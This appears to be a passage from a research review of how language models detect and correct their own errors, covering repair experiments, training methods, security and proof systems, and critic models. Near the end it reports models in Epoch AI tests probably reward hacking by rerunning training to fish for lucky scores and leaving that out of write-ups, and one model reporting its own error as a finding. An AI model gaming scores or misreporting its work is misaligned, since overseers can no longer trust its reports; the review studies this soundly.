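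Extra edits added so little partly because the models kept writing the same thing. In 48.9% of located attempts, the model restored the deleted code exactly. In `middle`, for example, the code around the gap might lead the model to write `return v` again, because it first wrote that line from the same context. This resembles anchoring, except that the model follows the surrounding code instead of a complete failed program.

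Located edits still did worse than fresh programs when Jha counted only attempts that changed the program, so repetition does not explain the whole loss. Jha also widened the edits by two lines on each side for 155 programs, which increased the typical edit from one line to five. The models then restored the original code in fewer than 5% of attempts, but the wider edits still did worse than fresh programs.

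Jha's experiment required the model to change the marked place and nothing else. An overseer who points to a line usually lets the model change other lines too, as Fan and colleagues did with Codex. The marked places were also statistical guesses, so the result doesn't show whether a fresh attempt would beat a repair at the true location.

### Agents restarted from a suspicious step

A located intervention can leave the model much more freedom. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents share a task, such as finding information on websites. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026).

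Their method uses a set of rules and a language model to find a step where something seems to have gone wrong, such as an agent repeating an action without progress or ignoring an error, so no person has to find it. The method then replays the recorded run up to that point, adds an instruction suited to the problem, and lets the agents continue. The table compares it with five alternatives, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

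| Method | Attempts allowed | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at the suspicious step with an instruction | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |
| Full rerun | 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Full rerun after self-reflection | 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Full rerun after another agent's criticism | 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Restart at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Restart at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |

The targeted restart repaired almost three times as many runs as full reruns did, using a third as many attempts. Jha's result went in the opposite direction, probably because the model in that experiment could rewrite only a few tokens, while the agents here could redo everything after the chosen step. The restart is closer to the backtracking that Tyen and colleagues used with PaLM 2, which also kept the beginning of an attempt and regenerated the rest.

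It is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right step, because the targeted restart included an instruction about the problem and the random restart did not. A fair test of location would give both restarts the same guidance or none. In 71% of the failures, replaying the run up to the mistake that human annotators had marked reused only two or three steps. If the automatic method usually chose similar points, most of its restarts kept little of the original run, and the instruction may have mattered more than the steps they kept.

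Luan and colleagues also set the model's randomness to zero, which probably made full reruns less varied than the fresh attempts in Verma's and Jha's experiments. The reruns still differed, perhaps because web pages and tool responses changed. When the researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 repetitions failed.

A rerun can also succeed without correcting the original problem. In one task, agents had to work out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they never obtained the weather records. In a full rerun, they gave the accepted answer of 30% but acknowledged relying on general historical patterns. The scoring counted this as a repair, although the agents still lacked the records.

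### Larger models and larger programs

The case for starting again is weaker for models larger than Verma's. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared writing five fresh programs with writing one and repairing it up to four times, on the 164 problems in HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) solved 131 with fresh attempts and 126 with repairs. Llama 3.3 70B (2024) solved 149 and 153, Llama 4 Scout (2025) solved 141 and 147, and Qwen3 32B (2025) solved 152 both ways. Repair used fewer tokens for every model, and less than half as many for Llama 3.3 70B.

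These differences are small, and the two methods used different randomness settings. Repair also had an advantage because its error messages came from the same tests that scored the programs. Still, the results fit Verma's finding that seeing a failed program hurts stronger models less.

That trend does not hold for every current model. In *CUDABeaver*, Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five attempts at repairing each of 213 faulty GPU programs. One procedure showed the model its previous failed repairs, and the other showed it only the original faulty program and error message at each attempt. Four models did better with their earlier repairs, including Qwen3.6-Plus (2026), by 9.9 points. But GPT-5.4 (2026), the strongest model in the test, did 5.6 points better without them.

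Both procedures kept the original faulty program, so this comparison tests whether a history of failed repairs helps, not whether blind resampling does. In a separate comparison, more detailed feedback raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 31.0% to 43.7% with the same limit of five attempts. Extra attempts cannot explain that gain, so Verma's finding that test output adds nothing measurable does not hold for every stronger model and harder task.

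The distinction between repairing a program and writing a new one may also be less clear for stronger models. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that models often regenerate a program when asked to debug it. The precision of edits by Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) dropped by 40 percentage points without an instruction to make minimal changes. A comparison of repairs with fresh attempts can therefore become a comparison of two new programs, one of which the model wrote while able to see the old version.

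Short functions also favour fresh attempts because a model can write a new 12-line function from its description alone. In a large project such as Django, each fresh attempt has to find the faulty code again, and telling the model where the error is saves it that search. When Al Awad and Ivanov gave agents the files that needed fixing, the agents solved more tasks with the same number of attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the average gain.

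Feedback from tests can also help in large projects. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a repair agent trained from Qwen3.5-35B (2026) solved 68.3% of SWE-bench Verified issues at first and 72.6% after revising its patches using tests written by another trained agent. Some of that gain could come from having a second attempt. The same repair agent reached 77.6% with tests known to fail before the correct fix and pass after it. Both conditions allowed revision, so the extra five points probably come from the better tests, which can reveal more wrong patches as well as help the agent correct them.

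## The same error shown as the model's own or as someone else's

A model that leaves an error in its answer may be unable to recognise the error, or it may not have checked. A reminder might be enough if it didn't check, but if it can't recognise the error, someone or something else has to find it. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by showing models the same error twice, once as their own work and once as someone else's.

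### Identical errors in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with labels marking who wrote each part. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used these labels to change only the apparent author of an error. In the simplest case, the error was answering 3 to the question "What is 1 + 1?" The model pointed out the mistake and gave 2 when the answer was in the user's message, but when its own reply began with the same words, it ended the reply there.

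Tsui tested 14 open-weight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that had no special training in long reasoning. The errors were in answers to 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school maths solutions that GPT-4.1 (2025) had altered, and 448 solutions to harder problems in which a language model had made a real mistake. The table shows how often the models then reached the right answer.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | Grade-school maths | Harder maths |
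|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Tsui defines the "blind spot" as one minus the ratio of the success rate on errors in the model's reply to the success rate on errors in the user's message, and it averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which Tsui tested separately, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. Models that can correct an error in one place have the knowledge to correct it in the other.

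Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. This is good evidence that the models could often correct themselves but didn't. Because every answer in these datasets is wrong, though, the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would have led a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Oracle stopping has the same limitation.

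Tsui also measured the average difference in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) between seeing the error in a user message and seeing it in its own output. Shifting the activity along this difference, towards the user-message state, raised the correction rate on grade-school maths from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

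### A wrong claim under a new label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's private reasoning and told the agent to audit that reasoning. In the other conditions, they first repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or a system note marked as memory, then gave the same instruction. A language model judged whether the agent had explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

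The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. In every task, the model had failed to correct the claim before it received the audit instruction. The table shows some of the results, calculated from the published baselines and gains.

| Model and subject | Claim only in own reasoning | Repeated as a user's message | Repeated as a memory note |
|---|---|---|---|
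| Llama-3.3-70B (2024), maths | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024), maths | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o (2024), maths | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), maths | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning (2025), maths | 53% | 50% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B (2025), maths | 77% | 93% | 93% |

The best label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of the 12 combinations. The other two were gpt-oss-20B and Qwen2.5-72B on a set of multiple-choice logic questions, where the models already caught most errors. Nine of the ten gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) identified the error in all 57 of its trials, whatever the label. Training in long reasoning therefore seems to reduce the effect, though it didn't remove it in Qwen3-30B.

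These comparisons change more than the label, because the second copy also singles out the claim that needs checking. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B by repeating the claim inside the agent's own reasoning, which raised the rate only from 17% to 23%, so repetition alone explains little. But putting the copy in plain brackets raised the rate to 33%, and a system note with a nonsense tag instead of "memory" reached only 30%. For this model, the word "memory" seems to matter more than the note coming from the system.

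The new label also made the models report errors without clearly improving their final answers. At baseline, Llama-3.3-70B never named the wrong claim, but it silently worked around the error and reached the right answer in 70% of the maths tasks. With the memory note, it named the error in 87% of tasks and got 57% of the final answers right, a drop that could be due to chance. Explicit reports help people reading the agent's work. But someone must know which claim is wrong before relabelling it, so the method doesn't replace an overseer who locates the error.

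### Inserted errors and natural ones

Both experiments keep the wording of the error constant, which is their main strength. Their weakness is that an inserted error isn't one the model would have made. A model that knows 5 × 16 is 80 can easily contradict a claim that it is 96, but it may still hold the misunderstanding that caused its own mistakes.

Tsui's test of natural errors suggests that this difference is large. Three small models from 2024 saw their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message and reached the right answer for only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and dataset. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.9% on the maths errors from ProcessBench, compared with 65.2% on inserted grade-school errors. Harder problems explain some of the gap, but without the two hardest sets the rate was still only 12.4%.

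Presenting natural errors as someone else's would lead these small models to correct about one in ten. They left the other nine uncorrected even when the errors appeared to be someone else's, which suggests inability more than a failure to check. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a result of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models miss their own errors in use.

Inserting work the model didn't write can also make a bias look smaller than it is. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged code more leniently when it appeared as their own, but mainly when they had actually written it.

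### Training a model to revise

If models don't check their work because their training data rarely shows it, training could help. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the data used to train models to follow instructions. The typical example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. On grade-school maths, its success rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for errors in its own reply and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for errors in the user's message. The fall also narrowed the gap between the two.

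An earlier attempt used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried the simpler method of training Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) on examples of good revisions. The model learned to correct the errors in those examples better than new errors of its own, and it often learned to leave its answers almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning also led to almost unchanged answers, because a model can get the same reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

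Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, which teaches the model to make real changes. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting an error therefore adds α to the reward, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one subtracts α, and an unchanged result earns no bonus.

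If the rewards are added up, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, while two right answers earn 2. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so a model could in principle earn more by getting the first attempt wrong. There is little sign that this happened, since first attempts improved on maths with Gemini 1.5 Flash and barely changed on code with Gemini 1.0 Pro (2023).

| Share of all problems | MATH, original model | MATH, SCoRe | HumanEval, original model | HumanEval, SCoRe |
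|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Second attempt right | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Wrong, then right | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| Right, then wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

Before SCoRe training, revision lowered the model's maths score by 11.2 points; afterwards, it raised the score by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, so the model had mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. The simpler alternative of training only the first attempt scored 61.8%. SCoRe's final score was 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems out of 500.

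The code results are better evidence that the model learned to fix errors, because most of the gain came from new corrections. The model saw no test results while revising, and it had trained on a different set of problems, MBPP. Extra attempts don't seem to explain SCoRe's benefit on maths either. With a total of 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while revising 16 answers once each and then voting raised it by 10.5.

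Kumar and colleagues also found that a model that can fix other models' errors may not be able to fix its own. A model trained on pairs of wrong and right programs repaired 59.8% of PaLM 2's faulty programs, almost the same as the 60.6% repaired by a model trained with SCoRe. But when it revised its own programs, its score fell by 1.8 points, while the SCoRe model's score rose by 12.2.

### Checking inside a chain of thought

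Newer reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" without being told to, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined whether this checking removes errors. They collected 3,427 chains of thought on maths problems from each of eight reasoning models from 2025 and marked every point where the model had reached a possible answer.

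More than 90% of the passages between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. This is partly because many first answers were already right, but the pattern also held on the hardest sets, where models had plenty of wrong answers to correct.

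Kang and colleagues then trained two small models on chains of thought cut off after either the first or the sixth answer. The longer chains raised accuracy by 4.05 points, but 3.75 points came from better first answers. Training on more checking seems to have taught the models to solve problems rather than to correct their solutions afterwards.

This method misses any correction that a model makes before its first answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how each step relates to earlier ones in chains of thought from models including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120B. The reasoning models checked intermediate steps an average of 19.1 times per chain and final answers 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was right in 64% of cases and the replacement in 84%, so the models often replaced correct steps, but the changes helped overall.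 About 80% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, partly because the models abandoned unproductive lines of reasoning.

*FoE* (2026) reports a weaker effect, with reflection removing only a very small share of errors. Its results on timing agree, however, because reflection became rarer, less complete and shallower after the first solution.

Reasoning models recover well from errors that someone else inserts. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) added wrong steps, invented facts and other disruptions to correct reasoning by nine open-weight models. The models usually reached the right answer anyway, and larger ones did so more often. Rewording the reasoning removed expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy, which suggests that phrases like "wait" help the models reach the right answer. But all nine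 models could already solve these problems, and another model had written the wrong steps, so recovery was probably easier than it would be from a model's own error.

Their results also update the 2023 finding that models can't locate reasoning errors. On the old PaLM 2 traces, o3 (2025) found the first wrong step 84% of the time and GPT-4 found it 40% of the time, averaged over the five tasks.

The best recent evidence on natural errors comes from agents that work through a computer's command line. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified when each of ten agents first had a complete solution. They recreated the computer's state at that point and ran the official tests, which the agents never saw. In one task, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. The agent then tried an address in another format, found that the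 script had treated the address as the database's name, and set out to fix the error.

The agents checked their complete solutions 99.5% of the time. They detected 61.4% of the wrong ones and repaired 49.4% of those they detected. Work after the first complete solution raised accuracy by an average of 25.4 points, far more than Kang and colleagues saw in maths. Running a program gives an agent new information, which rereading a proof does not. Still, when an agent checked its solution and found no error, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time. These agents clearly try to correct themselves, but they are limited by how well they can find and repair errors.

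### Known answers during training

SCoRe receives no information about its errors during use, but its training rewards came from comparing answers with known ones or from running tests. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models also commonly depends on known answers. Luo and colleagues' proposed remedy uses even more outside help. A smaller model writes a solution, and a stronger one, GLM-5.2 (2026), takes over to check and repair it. The smaller model then trains only on the stronger model's part of runs that pass the official tests. This raised Qwen3.5-27B (2026) from 46.4% to 63.3% on the command-line tasks, compared with 55.1% after training on the stronger model's complete runs.

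On one reading, the trained model does correct itself unaided, because nobody tells it anything about the error in front of it and the known answers used in training were for other problems. People also learn to check their work from teachers who mark it, and we still credit them with finding their own mistakes later. This is the reading that matters when deciding whether a model needs an overseer in daily use.

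The other reading is that the overseer helped earlier, during training. Training can reward a good revision only where a person or a test can already tell right from wrong. The model may therefore learn to check the kinds of work that people could check anyway, and its success there would be weak grounds for trusting it with work that nobody can judge.

Which reading is more useful depends on how far the skill spreads beyond the training tasks. There is some evidence that it spreads: more than 98% of Tsui's training examples were not about maths, yet the blind spot shrank on maths. Luo and colleagues' training on command-line tasks changed results on SWE-bench Verified by −2.2, +2.2 and +4.3 points for three model sizes, so the benefit was small and uneven. All these tests use tasks with known answers, which the researchers need to score the models, so the results can't show whether the skill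 extends to tasks without known answers.

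## Recent systems that find faults without a person pointing to them

Agents that repair GitHub issues start from a bug report, so a person has already noticed the failure. Several recent systems instead search for errors that nobody has reported, which tests detection and localization as well as repair. People still help, mostly by deciding in advance what counts as an error.

### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

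DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the results, calls it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and fix security flaws. According to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), the rules banned human interaction, and teams scored points for finding flaws in open-source software, proving they existed and patching them correctly.

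The organisers planted 63 flaws for the final. The seven competing systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They therefore patched 80% of the flaws they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. These totals include a flaw if any of the seven systems found it, so they overstate what a typical system could do alone.

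No person told the systems where the flaws were. In some tasks, though, they received a recent change to the code and had to look for a flaw it had introduced, which narrowed the search considerably. External monitoring software also helped with detection. To prove a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the program fail in a way the software recognised. Each system decided when to submit a patch, and the scoring penalised inaccurate submissions.

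Nobody ran the same systems with the true locations, so the retained share for the final can only be roughly estimated. If the systems had been told where the nine missed flaws were and had patched them at the same 80% rate, they would have produced about seven more patches. The retained share would then be 43/50, or 86%, close to the figure for agents that had to find the right files for GitHub issues. This estimate could be too low, because the missed flaws were probably harder to patch too. It could also be too high, because an input that crashes a program doesn't always show the cause, so the true location might have helped with some of the 11 flaws that the systems found but didn't patch.

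Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, saw evidence that finding a flaw may help a system patch it. This is plausible, since a system that has built a crashing input has learned something about how the failure happens. The patch rate could also be high because the systems found the easier flaws.

The systems found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 more by March 2026 in a follow-up programme that offered prizes for work on important software.

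### Security patches under a stricter standard

Patching looks much less reliable when the standard is higher. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 2026) patch six serious, complex vulnerabilities that people had already identified. In some runs the model had a single attempt, in some it could revise its patch after feedback from a validator, and in others it could explore freely. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and introduced no errors into the program's behaviour.

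Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. GenProg and CodeStory had produced the same kind of patch. Mierczuk and colleagues at the security company 1Password conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known vulnerabilities.

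Six vulnerabilities are too few to support that conclusion, especially as the researchers chose complex ones and deliberately gave the models wrong or incomplete information in some runs. But the experiment does show that a model can have information about a flaw and still fail to repair it, so the DARPA patch rate shouldn't be read as the rate for difficult flaws in general.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

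A proof can rule out failures that tests miss. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it had found.

The work began with fuzz tests that people had already written. These tests call part of a library with huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes, so they can only show that none of the inputs they tried caused a failure. According to a Russian-language report on the project (OpenNET, 2026), software converted each test into a formal specification, and Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program crash. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, written for Rocq, a program that checks each logical step.

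While writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

Trying to write a proof helps with both detecting and locating bugs. If some input crashes the program, no valid proof exists, and the attempt gets stuck at a step that concerns a particular part of the code. Claude still has to work out whether it is stuck because the program is wrong or because it hasn't found the right argument. Rocq cannot settle that question, but it rejects invalid proofs however convincing they look, so Claude can stop once Rocq accepts a proof. No person had to locate the bugs, though people had earlier written tests that specify which code to run and treated a crash as a failure.

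EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover 239 starting points for tests and assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system. The proofs show that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but they don't show that the libraries are correct. The faulty `middle` function from the beginning would pass such a test, because it returns the wrong number without crashing.

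Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this point about a smaller project. An Anthropic engineer gave Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) a couple of short prompts to translate one of the company's software packages into formal languages, which led to 16 sets of changes fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real but argue that the exercise doesn't show the rest of the code is correct, because a proof covers only the formal version and the properties somebody chose to state. If the model also writes the formal version, it can misunderstand the program there, just as it can in the code. The FaithSieve experiment on mathematical proofs had the same problem when Lean confirmed a claim that differed from the original.

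Bugs like the one in `middle` are called logic bugs. The program breaks a rule about how it should behave, often one its developers never wrote down, so automated tools rarely detect them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using language models to find them, on historical bugs and in a search for unknown ones. The simplest methods worked best. To find a logic bug, a model first has to infer what the program should do, without a failing test or crash to help.

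### A proof writer trained by its critic

A flawed proof written in ordinary language doesn't crash as faulty code can, so a system that revises such proofs needs another source of criticism. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model, called the verifier, to provide it. Mathematical experts graded proofs that another model had written for competition problems, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to predict the grade and explain it. If the experts gave a grade of s and the verifier predicted s′, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

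A verifier can get the full reward even if it puts the error in the wrong place. Suppose a proof divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and the experts give it 0. A verifier that overlooks the division but objects to a correct step, and so also gives 0, gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to judge whether the faults the verifier described were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's score. The average quality of the explanations, as scored by this model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted grades as accurately as before.

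The proof writer then trained against the verifier. At first it could improve a proof using outside criticism, but when asked to assess its own proof it tended to call it correct, even where the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues responded by having it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarding both, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the assessment. These are the rewards in the clearest cases, assuming that the explanations are sound wherever the grade is right:

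| Grade of the proof | Writer's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A writer that can't solve a problem therefore does better by admitting it, and better still by using its self-assessment to fix the proof before submitting it, which is what the training was meant to produce.

On the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs and generated 64 assessments of each. It revised the best candidates using those criticisms, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 assessments or after 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs only after the system had finished.

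During the search, models detected errors, located them and decided when to stop. This is among the strongest evidence for unaided self-correction in mathematics, particularly because the system could usually identify real problems in the proofs it failed to complete. Experts had helped earlier by providing grades for training, but in the last two rounds of training the models' combined judgments replaced new human grades.

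The competition results don't show how much correction contributed. A single round with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each requires 4,096 assessments. Some of the gain must come from having so many proofs to choose from, since a verifier that can pick out a good proof helps even if no proof improves. A verifier can also accept invalid proofs, as GPT-5.5 (2026) did in AdvancedMathBench.

A formal proof checker removes that risk. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

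Lean reports the line at which a proof fails, so it detected errors, did much of the work of locating them, and showed when the proof was finished. Claude still had to work out why a step failed and how to repair it, thousands of times, without a person marking the errors. Mathematicians had already supplied the overall argument, since Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Claude was also in little danger of proving the wrong thing, compared with the libraries, because the final theorem takes only a line to state.

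### Critics that report to human reviewers

When no program can check the result, a model can still look for flaws and leave a person to decide whether they are real. This reverses the usual roles, in which the person points to the error.

In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries, using critiques that people had written (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). The models' critiques helped reviewers notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more useful critiques and could improve their own summaries by using critiques of them. But the tests suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge about flaws that their critiques left out. FLARE's later success at locating errors with the help of another model's word probabilities is consistent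 with that finding.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 (2023). People inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just caught it. CriticGPT then learned to write such reviews. On code with natural errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than they did.

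CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. A longer list of reported bugs tends to contain more real ones and more invented ones, so counting only the real bugs caught favors critics that report too many. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they helped mostly by rejecting false alarms.

Newer models produce far more reports. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview (2026) to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Independent security firms assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The other 165 reports described flaws that didn't exist, and 493 overstated the severity of real ones.

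This is a strong result for detection and localization, since nobody had told the model that these projects contained errors. But it doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed, and the reports not yet assessed may be less accurate.

The share of reported flaws that are invented also depends on how many real ones exist. Suppose a critic catches 90% of faulty functions and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. In a project with 100 faulty functions out of 1,000, it makes 90 correct reports and nine false ones, so 91% of its reports are correct. Once developers have fixed all but ten of the faulty functions, the same critic makes nine correct reports and about ten false ones. Its reports become less trustworthy as the code improves, for much the same reason that revision becomes riskier as a model's first answers improve.

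Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) says that searching for flaws is now easy to spread across many copies of a model, and that the bottleneck is now confirming, ranking and patching them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the models that do the searching, but the assessment figures support it, since the firms had got through only 28% of the reported flaws. In this kind of work, people are now needed more for deciding which reported errors to act on than for finding them.

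### Research tasks without a dependable checker

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on research, where a result can look finished and still be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (both 2026) each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for improving a trained language model. Epoch compared their results with those of a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. By coincidence, that method has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes.

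Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for its slower training and excluded improvements outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level without any real improvement. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or that they drew on existing work.

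The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores, so this wasn't simply a failure to detect an error. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, meaning the models pursued a high score instead of the goal it was meant to measure, though they don't rule out confusion.

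Each training run produced a score, which gave the models a kind of external checker, but the score couldn't show whether a method was better or the run was lucky. An overseer who trusted the score would have accepted the result. One who asked the models to review their work might have learned nothing more, because the models had already noticed the problem and carried on. The repair experiments don't cover this case, because they assume that a model will try to remove an error it finds.

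Some newer models failed for a different reason. Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) had probably seen the human method in training and tried to implement it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. The method was known to work, so the implementation or its settings were most likely at fault, but Fable 5.1 apparently treated the bad results as evidence against the method.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested models on the organisation's everyday work, describes a similar mistake. GPT-6 Astra (2026) ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Its results contained evidence of an error, but nobody was there to tell it that it had made one.

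Epoch's next round used newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) averaged 82% on the hand-graded criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

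They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious problem for self-correction, because a model must recognise when a revision is better than what it already has. If it favours its own first version over a better one by someone else, it may stop too early or not look for improvements at all. The preference resembles the leniency towards their own code that Khullar and colleagues found, although here the two versions differed in quality and style as well as authorship.

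The external checker may not fully explain why Epoch's results differ from those in software and formal mathematics, because the tasks also differ in other ways. Inventing a training method may be harder than patching a planted flaw, and a grader's standard for good research is less definite than a rule against crashes. Some of the failures, such as reusing existing ideas, have little to do with detecting errors.

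Epoch's tasks also show that models can do well without an automatic checker. In the November round, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor. Hong and colleagues earlier removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, so there was seldom anything to correct.
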